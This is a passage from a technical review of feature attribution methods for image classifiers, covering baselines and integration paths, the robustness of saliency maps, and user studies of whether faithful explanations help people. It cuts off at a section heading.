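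Zhang and colleagues had already conceded much of this in a revised version, which Kavak and Wachinger cite. The revision states that the ideal method coincides with Integrated Gradients, and no longer claims that its paths stay among realistic images. Its learned paths, which only approximate optimal transport, were on average 1% to 2% longer than a straight line. Zhang and colleagues also compared a learned path with the straight line between the same endpoints, on a subset of the small photographs in CIFAR-10:

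| Version | Deletion to black (lower is better) | Deletion by blurring (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, original baseline | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Learned baseline, learned path | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.430 |
| Learned baseline, straight line | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.429 |

The straight line did slightly better on both deletion tests, and the learned path did slightly better on insertion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that curving the path brought no consistent advantage, and suggest that the learned baseline contributed to the improvement. They still defend optimal transport as a principled way to choose a baseline, and their comparison does not rule that out.

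### Four controlled comparisons

Kavak and Wachinger tested both the path and the baseline on a larger scale, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 pictures of cats and dogs and 1,020 pictures of flowers. Their two classifiers were ResNet-50 and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer. They also used two generative models, the flow model PixelDiT, whose paths are fairly straight, and a diffusion model, whose paths are more curved.

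They began with the full method, in which the generative model supplies the baseline and the path, and simplified it in stages. First, they replaced the path with a straight line between the same endpoints. Then they shuffled the baselines, so that each image got another image's noise. Third, they compared the full method with a straight-line path that started from Gaussian noise, clamped to valid pixel values, and used no generative model.

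The fourth comparison tested whether extra computation is more useful for averaging over baselines or over paths. One method averaged over straight lines from 16 random baselines. The other averaged over 16 paths from a single random baseline, on which the pixels changed at different random rates.

The methods were compared on nine metrics. Five, including deletion and insertion, measured faithfulness by altering pixels. Three measured plausibility, meaning how well the map picked out the labelled object, and were unavailable for the flowers. The ninth measured how similar the maps for two classes were, with lower values better. This made 48 tests for each comparison and generative model. The table shows the number of tests in which the first method was significantly better or worse than the second, after correction for multiple testing, and the average change in the deletion and insertion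 scores.

| Comparison | Generative model | Better / no difference detected / worse | Deletion (negative is better) | Insertion (positive is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line against learned path | PixelDiT | 10 / 25 / 13 | +0.001 | −0.002 |
| | Diffusion | 33 / 12 / 3 | −0.019 | +0.013 |
| Shuffled against matched baselines | PixelDiT | 16 / 28 / 4 | −0.012 | +0.009 |
| | Diffusion | 17 / 28 / 3 | −0.010 | +0.009 |
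| Random noise and straight line against full method | PixelDiT | 23 / 20 / 5 | −0.010 | +0.012 |
| | Diffusion | 40 / 8 / 0 | −0.029 | +0.027 |
| 16 baselines against 16 paths | None | 40 / 7 / 1 | −0.009 | +0.041 |

Many of these differences are small, and with more than a thousand images even a small difference can be statistically significant. For the diffusion model, shuffling the baselines improved deletion by 0.12 to 0.31 standard deviations of the difference between images. If those differences are normally distributed, the shuffled version did better on roughly 55% to 62% of images. Straightening the diffusion paths had an effect of 0.11 to 0.47 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 55% to 68% of images.

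The method with 16 random baselines, which Kavak and Wachinger call Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients, did best overall. Among the 15 methods in their benchmark, it ranked first on seven metrics and second on the other two. These are averages over the datasets and classifiers:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
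|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.612 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.478 |
| PixelDiT baseline and path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.585 |
| Diffusion baseline and path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.613 |
| One Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| One Gaussian baseline, 16 paths | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.545 |
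| 16 Gaussian baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

The ranking makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. It leaves out three methods that ran only on ResNet-50, and one of these, Guided Grad-CAM, was better on average than the winner at locating the object on that network. The winner also used 16 times as many gradient calculations as the single-path methods. With one Gaussian baseline, it did better than Expected Gradients on six metrics and worse on three, so the benchmark does not show that noise is a better baseline than real images.

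### How much the comparisons settle

The evidence against matched baselines is the clearest. Shuffling them improved deletion scores for every dataset, classifier and generative model tested. It should have made the explanations worse if the noise that a generative model assigns to an image carried useful information about that image. This result also counts against the remaining role that Zhang and colleagues give to optimal transport, although noise from these models only approximates the ideal pairing.

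The evidence on paths is more mixed. For PixelDiT, the learned path won more tests than the straight line, 13 to 10. Kavak and Wachinger fairly describe this as no consistent gain, but it does not show that the two paths are equivalent. The straight line's clear win over the diffusion path may be partly numerical. A program approximates the integral in about 100 steps, which is harder on a curved path, and Kavak and Wachinger acknowledge that their comparisons do not separate the effect of the path from that of the approximation.

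The results also undermine the argument about unnatural images. A straight path from random noise to a photograph passes through noisy copies of the photograph, which are hardly more natural than darkened ones. If unnatural images were the main problem with Integrated Gradients, this path should have done badly, but it matched or beat the generated paths in most tests.

Deletion tests tend to favour explanations that define absence as the tests do. Kavak and Wachinger replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images. On their scale, where black is −1 and white is 1, the ImageNet averages for the three colours lie between −0.19 and −0.03, and the Gaussian baselines average 0, so the test and the winning method define absence in almost the same way. This helps explain why black baselines did poorly. It cannot explain why straightening a path or shuffling the baselines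 did no harm, because both sides of those comparisons used the same set of baselines.

The fourth comparison has a similar weakness, because its design gave some advantage to using more baselines. In a linear function, one random baseline gives the score $w_i(x_i-b_i)$ along every path, so averaging over paths does not reduce the randomness from $b_i$. Averaging over 16 baselines cuts the resulting spread in the score to a quarter. A fairer test would start the 16 paths from a plain grey image, which none of the 15 methods used as a baseline.

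Kavak and Wachinger's claim that "path design is overrated" is also broader than their results support. Averaging 16 paths from one Gaussian baseline lowered the deletion score from 0.127 to 0.099, about three quarters of the improvement from using 16 baselines. Guided Integrated Gradients, which changes the path but keeps the black baseline, beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on seven of the nine averages. Paths that need no generative model may still be worth studying. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim and Lee, 2026) builds one by adding an image's broad structure before its details, and reports cleaner maps and better scores than existing path methods.

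Theory showed that the baseline and the path have different effects, that a path can only redistribute credit, and that exact optimal transport gives no curved path. It could not show which baseline would do best or whether the small curves in learned paths would help, so those questions needed experiments. Kavak and Wachinger did not test methods that follow paths inside a generative model's compressed representation of images, such as Manifold Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge that generative models may be valuable when an explanation needs a realistic alternative image. For example, a doctor who wants to know how a scan differs from that of a healthy patient needs such an image as the baseline, because a comparison with random noise would answer a different question, however well the noise baseline scored.

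## Whether failures come from the explanation or from the network

When an attribution map is noisy, or changes after a tiny change to the image, the method may be misrepresenting the network. The map may also be accurate, because the network itself may respond to scattered pixels or behave differently on two nearly identical images. A user can't tell which from the map alone. A new baseline or path changes only the method, so it can fix only faults in the method.

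### Raw scores and probabilities

A classifier computes a raw score $f_i(x)$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Many attribution methods explain the raw score that a network gives a class before the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the probabilities do not determine this score. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax. But it changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

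For example, let the score for "cat" be $2x_1$ and the score for "dog" be $2x_2$, with the input $(1,1,1)$, and add $g=5x_3-2x_1$ to both.

| | Original network | After adding $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "cat" | $2x_1$ | $5x_3$ |
| Score for "dog" | $2x_2$ | $2x_2-2x_1+5x_3$ |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of the "cat" score | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of "cat" | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

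The two networks classify every input identically. But the gradient of the altered network's "cat" score assigns all the attribution to $x_3$, which has no effect on any probability. Linear methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients have the same problem, because they add the attribution for $g$ to the attribution for $f_i$.

Log-probabilities escape the ambiguity because

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j .$$

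Adding $g$ adds $\nabla g$ to the first term. Because the probabilities add up to 1, it also adds $\nabla g$ to the sum, so the two cancel. Explaining the difference between two classes' raw scores also works because the added gradients cancel.

Each of these gradients correctly describes the function it was computed from. The mistake is reading an explanation of the raw score as an explanation of the classification, which a user can correct by choosing another output to explain. Deletion tests need the same correction, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in the raw score.

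*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the effect on VGG-19. In an altered copy of the network, maps computed from raw scores were badly distorted, while maps computed from probabilities were unchanged. This shows that the problem is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it. Log-probabilities also have a weakness. With two classes, the gradient of $\log p_1$ is $p_2(\nabla f_1-\nabla f_2)$, so when the network is 99.9% certain of class 1, only a thousandth of the difference between the two gradients remains, and small disturbances can outweigh it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods of the Grad-CAM family tended to do better when they explained probabilities, but methods that integrate gradients did better with raw scores.

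If training leaves $g$ free, it is surprising that gradients of raw scores are ever readable. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that $e^{f_i(x)}$ roughly estimates how common an image like $x$ is within class $i$. The gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical of its class. They trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes: an ordinary network, one with a penalty that improved this estimate, one with a penalty that worsened it, and one with a penalty on large gradients. In each test image, they then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the average colour. Accuracy fell least in the network with the improved estimate and the one with the gradient penalty, and most in the network with the worsened estimate. The quality of the maps therefore depended on training, because the method was the same throughout.

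Gradients from the two better networks also identified unimportant pixels in the ordinary network, more successfully than its own gradients did. This result is harder to accept as evidence about explanations, because a map computed without the ordinary network cannot reflect anything peculiar to it. Maps may score well on the test simply because they pick out the object, which any competent network relies on.

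### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a test that changes only the encoding of the input and keeps the network's behaviour fixed. For example, if the network computes $f(x)=2x$ and the input is $x=1$, adding 2 to every input and adjusting the network to compensate changes the function to $\tilde f(x)=2x-4$ and the input to 3.

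| | $f(x)=2x$ at 1 | $\tilde f(x)=2x-4$ at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 in both | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved from 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |

Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel range of handwritten digits from 0 to 1 into −1 to 0 and adjusted the network's first layer to match. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gave identical maps, because they defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which moved with the shift. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, this baseline no longer followed the shift, and the checkerboard appeared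 in the maps.

The test is unfair to Integrated Gradients as a method. If a pattern $m$ is added to both the input and the baseline, the difference $(x+m)-(b+m)$ is still $x-b$, and the gradients along the line between them don't change, so neither do the scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved this for the path method on which Integrated Gradients is based. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a model that takes a temperature as input. Someone who converts the model and the reading from Fahrenheit to Celsius has to convert the baseline too. Leaving the baseline at 0 means comparing the reading with 32°F instead of 0°F, so the score should change.

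However, the test is fair to users, because many of them leave the baseline at zero without checking what zero represents. If a program subtracts the average colour from each image before the network sees it, a baseline of zero is the average colour, not black. The test is also fair to gradient times input, because its formula fixes the baseline at zero and the user cannot convert it.

If the test had changed a feature's units instead of shifting it, the gradient would have failed, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would have passed. Guided backpropagation passes the shift test even though its maps barely depend on the class, so passing is weak evidence of faithfulness.

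### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed images so slightly that people could not see the difference and the network kept the same label. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. When they moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each method. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so the overlap figure overstates the damage a viewer would see. Changes of the same size chosen to disrupt the maps did far more harm and could move the highlighted area to another part of the picture. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, which is a reason to have an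 interested party's explanation checked independently.

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are broken. The gradient correctly describes the network at each image, they argue, and the maps differ because the network is fragile. A small function illustrates both the strength of this argument and its limits. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute, and change each feature by 0.01:

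| | At (1, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.1$ | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

Every entry is correct by its own definition, and the gradient does reverse. But the output does not change, so only the function's slope is fragile. A user who wants to know which features support the output can get a stable answer from SmoothGrad or the Shapley value without changing the network.

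Large inputs make the problem worse. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, a small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by about $H\delta$. For a single nonlinear unit $h(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n)$ whose inputs each move by at most $\varepsilon$, the relative change in the gradient is at most about

$$\varepsilon\,\left|\frac{h''}{h'}\right|\sum_i|w_i| .$$

With $n$ equal weights whose squares add up to 1, the sum is $\sqrt n$, which is 10 for 100 features and about 387 for 150,000. This fits another of their findings, that maps of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 were harder to disturb than maps of ImageNet photographs. But the formula can't explain why rankings change, because in a single unit every feature's gradient changes by the same factor. A reversal requires several units, as in the maximum.

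### Limits on how much the scores can change

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove how stable the Shapley value, occlusion and similar methods must be. Suppose that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. If absent features take baseline values, or values drawn from the data without regard to the features that are present, then

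$$\lVert a(x)-a(x')\rVert\le 2\sqrt n\,L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

For the maximum function, $L$ is 1 and the input moved by 0.014, so the Shapley scores could have moved by at most 0.04, and they moved by 0.014. The Integrated Gradients scores moved by 1.41, a hundred times as far as the input. Gradient methods don't guarantee a limit on how far the scores move unless the function's slope, as well as its output, changes at a limited rate.

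Drawing absent features conditionally on the present ones replaces $L$ with $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the absent features changes with the present ones. Strong correlations can make $M$ large. Conditional sampling has an advantage when the network changes instead of the input. For the Shapley value, the scores of two networks differ by at most $2\sqrt n$ times the largest difference between their outputs. Under conditional sampling, this largest difference is taken only over realistic inputs, while the other rules also include unrealistic ones.

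Lin and colleagues prove that replacing the Shapley value with another summary cannot avoid the factor $2\sqrt n$ if each feature's score has to lie between its smallest and largest effect when added to other features. The remaining quantity, $L$, is a property of the network, and they conclude that "attribution robustness in some sense reduces to model robustness". In their experiments, Shapley scores for wine-quality data and handwritten digits changed less when the networks had been trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$.

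The bound is loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. For 50,000 pixels, $2\sqrt n$ is about 447. The bound also limits the size of the changes, not the order of the features. For the maximum function, occlusion gives scores of (0.01, 0) and then (0, 0.01), which easily satisfies the bound but reverses the ranking. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten also divides $L$ by ten but leaves the rankings unchanged.

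### Gradients that highlight an irrelevant block

Attribution scores can be stable and still highlight the wrong features. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a square patch that was the same for both classes. The digit was on top in half the images. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the whole patch almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the patch.

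Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they trained networks on images with the digit always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting with ten features, where one of the first five equals the label (1 or −1) and the other nine are zero. If training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, it converges to a particular kind of classifier, and at least one classifier of that kind has a gradient that is equally large on the first five features and zero on the last five.

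This gradient is correct, since a signal in any of the five places would change the output. When the signal is in $x_2$, three other methods (gradient times input, occlusion, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline) give credit to $x_2$ alone, because the other features are already zero. So in the simplified problem, switching to a different method removes the leak.

The leak persisted in the images, where Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the irrelevant block too. The occlusion result is the most informative because occlusion measures actual changes in the output, so its map reflected something the networks did. Their scores must have changed when a small square covered part of the block, even though blanking the whole block did not change the predicted label. Perhaps a half-covered block looks a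 little like a digit.

Changing the network did help, since none of the methods leaked after adversarial training. This trains a network on images altered slightly to increase its error as much as possible, which makes its predictions robust to small changes. Shah and colleagues found the same contrast between ordinary and robust networks on ordinary photographs, using a variant of ROAR. They retrained networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients or only those with the smallest. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and ten groups of ImageNet classes, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy when fewer than 40% were kept. For robust networks, the pixels with the largest gradients gave higher accuracy at every level. The results were similar for gradients of the loss, which is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so the ambiguity of raw scores cannot be the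 whole explanation. Retraining still measures what the data contain, so the experiment with blocks is better evidence about what a network uses.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why robust networks have cleaner maps. If each pixel can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest increase in the loss $\ell$ is approximately

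$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i\delta_i\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}=\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

Training against the worst case acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute gradients, and such penalties tend to push small values to zero. The map has fewer bright pixels because the network itself is sensitive to fewer pixels.

The robust networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments were less accurate on unaltered images. Their clean maps also describe only those networks, so a hospital that wants to understand the network it already uses learns nothing about it from the maps of a robust replacement.

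### Testing a method separately from the network

Standard robustness tests compare a method's maps for nearby inputs and score the method badly if the maps differ. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that such tests often measure the network's weakness, because the network may treat two images differently even when they look alike to a person. In one of their examples, adding noise of at most 0.05 to an image made the network misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of at most 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. It would be suspicious if the maps for the misclassified copies matched the original's.

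They propose comparing the map of $x$ only with maps of nearby inputs $\tilde x$ that get almost the same raw score for the predicted class. The measure is the average distance between the two maps,

$$\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\,\lVert a(x)-a(\tilde x)\rVert,\qquad |f(x)-f(\tilde x)|\le\delta .$$

To find such inputs, they train a separate image generator for each image. They tested the measure on digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, each time with one well-trained network and one trained for only one or two passes through the data. An older sensitivity measure ranked the methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, for example, it placed Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the barely trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

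A measure of the method alone should give a consistent ranking, but similar outputs do not guarantee that similar explanations are correct. The two inputs to the maximum are close together and have exactly the same output, yet their true gradients are as different as they could be. The measure would count this difference as a fault of the gradient method. It would also give a perfect score to a method that returned the same map for every image. Shah and colleagues point out that a correct explanation of an unstable network has to be unstable. In the experiments of Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, measured as the correlation between summed scores and changes in output. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity.

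A method may not have a single robustness score. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measured the instability of Grad-CAM++ as 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on a vision transformer, although a few extreme images dominate the second figure. On a different transformer, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM. Attention Rollout, which traces a transformer's attention weights back to the image, had a very low instability of 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compared three convolutional networks on medical images and found that switching between two gradient methods could reverse the networks' stability ranking.

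### Which failures a better method can cure

A better choice of method or settings can fix a failure when the network's relevant behaviour stays the same and only the description of it changes. Explaining log-probabilities avoids the ambiguity of raw scores, and shifting the baseline along with the data removes the effect of the shift. When the network's slope jumps but its output does not, averaging over nearby inputs or removing features gives a more stable explanation, as long as the user wants to know about more than very small changes.

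No attribution method can fix a network whose output changes sharply between nearly identical images or responds to an irrelevant patch. Smoothing the attribution map would only hide the problem from an auditor. Fixing it requires training a different network, with weight decay, adversarial training or, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proposes, training that reduces the curvature of the learned function. Such training can also make gradients more informative, because a gradient constrains a function's outputs at other inputs only when the function's slope and curvature are limited, as Günther and colleagues prove.

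Suppose an attribution map highlights a tumour in one scan and a corner of the frame in an almost identical one. Users can test whether the explanation or the network is at fault by altering the highlighted pixels in both scans and recording the log-probability of cancer. If covering the corner lowers it in the second scan but not in the first, the network is at fault. If neither covering the corner nor moderately changing its pixels has an effect in either scan, users should try another attribution method before retraining the network.

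## Whether faithful explanations help people

Many people who receive an attribution map can only look at it, because checking it by altering the highlighted pixels takes time and access to the network. User studies can test whether looking at the map is useful to them, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that such studies remain comparatively rare and that most evaluations rely on automatic measures. Critics of the field go further, saying that researchers often declare a method successful after looking at its maps or computing a metric, and seldom check whether it helps anyone with a practical task.

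### Learning to predict a network from its maps

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to test whether maps could teach them to predict an image network's outputs. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers and the maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test mattered because a map can give away the answer without teaching anything about the network.

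The measure of usefulness compares these participants with others who studied the same images without maps:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ examples with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ examples without maps})}.$$

Colin and colleagues summarise the three sessions with the area under the curve, which here is roughly the average. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

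Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants after screening. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow. In the second, a network classified leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used two ImageNet classes that a network often confused, kit foxes and red foxes. Half of the network's answers in that experiment were wrong. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over having no maps.

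| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People's average accuracy on the huskies and wolves rose from about 62% to 82% with Grad-CAM. On the foxes, people averaged about 60% without maps, and no method improved on that.

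The results don't match the assessments from Deng and colleagues' theory, under which Grad-CAM is flawed. They fit somewhat better with the view that the right method depends on the question. A coarse map is enough to show that a network uses the snow in an image, but probably not to show which veins of a leaf it uses.

### Why the maps failed on the foxes

One of the three explanations Colin and colleagues considered for the failure was that the maps of the foxes might have been less faithful, but the maps' deletion scores showed no pattern that would account for it. Across methods, the relation between deletion scores and usefulness was weak and perhaps negative. This is a reason to distrust deletion scores as a guide to usefulness, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness itself because deletion rankings are so unstable.

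The maps might also have been too complicated. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but complexity had no clear relation to usefulness for the leaves, and the maps of the foxes were not noticeably more complex than the others.

The explanation they favour is close to Rudin's objection that saliency maps show which parts of an image the network used, but not how it used them. If a map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responded to the ear's length, colour or outline. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes would look to a person. The maps helped less when these regions were more alike, and they were most alike for the foxes. The correlation was strong, but it rests on only three tasks,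 which also differed in their networks and in how much participants already knew.

In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) adds that part of the problem may be that the network relies on features people would not use. One remedy is to train networks to imitate human explanations. Another is to extract the visual patterns, or concepts, that a network responds to and show them to the user.

### Changing only the correctness of the map

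Comparisons between real methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the maps also differ in sharpness and complexity. Baer and colleagues avoided this by constructing the maps themselves. They showed 200 people wavy lines, each 200 points long. A peak or valley 30 points wide determined each line's class, and other random peaks and valleys made it hard to spot. Each map highlighted a stretch of the line that overlapped the decisive part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 examples with feedback, participants used the maps to predict the class of 20 more lines.

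| Overlap with the decisive part | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so moving the highlighted stretch by 9 of its 30 points was enough to remove most of the benefit. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, and reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Because only the position of the highlight varied, this is the best evidence that making an explanation more correct can make it more useful.

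Correct maps were not sufficient, though. With maps that were correct by construction, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, while many others stayed near chance. The maps showed where the decisive part was but not what it meant, so participants had to discover for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other.

The experiment used a simulated classifier and tested only one kind of map error, a shifted highlight. Scattered errors, which are common in real maps, might do less harm or more. Every group saw a map, so the results also can't show whether a badly placed highlight is worse than no highlight.

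Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, although the group's accuracy was close to chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the maps were fully correct. This is a problem for studies such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which asked 65 graduate students whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. The students' answers measure satisfaction, and satisfied users may still be unable to predict what the network will do.

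### Readers who add up the scores

Attributions have helped people more with small tables of data. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict a model's classifications of wines, incomes or forests from five features. Some participants trained with SHAP or LIME scores drawn as bars for and against a label, some with only the positive scores, and some with none. Those who trained with scores generally predicted better, even when they couldn't see the scores during the test.

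In an earlier study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud. Everyone who saw both positive and negative scores added up the bars, at least roughly. People can often get the answer this way when the scores are visible, so the test with hidden scores is better evidence that they learned something about the model.

Adding up the bars also gives completeness a practical value. Suppose a model chooses label A when $f$ is positive and label B when it is negative, with

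$$f=3x_1x_2-4x_3,$$

a baseline of $(0,0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1,1)$. The output is −1, so the model chooses B. The Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and −4, which add up to −1. The occlusion scores are 3, 3 and −4, which add up to 2, so a reader who adds them will predict A. An axiom can therefore predict which scores will mislead a person, once we know how that person reads them.

Participants who saw only positive scores used less consistent strategies. Some ignored the scores, and a few treated a feature's importance as if it were the feature's value. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that methods that discard negative scores, such as Grad-CAM, may be harder to interpret for this reason. But nobody can add up the scores of 50,000 pixels by eye, so the success with five bars may not extend to images.

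### Judging a single prediction

People often have to decide whether to accept a network's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave this task to 320 lay participants in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Everyone saw the image, the network's label and its confidence. Most groups also saw an explanation, either a map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One type of map came from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier.

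| Additional information | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the most influential pixels | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The network mislabeled two thirds of the chosen images, some of which Nguyen and colleagues had altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, so all the groups that judged dog breeds trusted the network too much.

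When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often they occur in ImageNet, people who saw maps beat the network alone by 6 to 8 percentage points. About 4 of those points came from having a person check the network's label and confidence. The prominent-object map also helped, so the rest of the gain need not come from learning anything about the network.

Nguyen and colleagues also found little correlation (at most 0.22) between people's accuracy and how well a map overlapped the labelled object. Overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so this result does not show that faithfulness is unimportant. The experiment also left out Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the methods with the strongest axioms, because their maps had seemed too noisy to be useful in a pilot study.

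In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people in each. When participants saw one prediction about a bird's species with its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible species, without names, and had to choose the right one. They succeeded 71% of the time when the network was right and 26% when it was wrong, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

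The results for BagNet are especially informative because its map is faithful by design, showing exactly the evidence that the network adds up. Participants still could not read it reliably. To find the species that BagNet had predicted, they only had to pick the map with the most evidence, but they managed this 50% of the time when the network was right and 30% when it was wrong.

Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a bird with learned examples, but these had a similar problem. For one of them, ProtoTree, participants' ratings of how alike two patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's. Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they said they would give up an explained model only for an unexplained one that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

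More recent work finds the same risk with explanations in words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions, largely when those predictions were wrong, and did not meaningfully change people's accuracy.

### Looking for a faulty model

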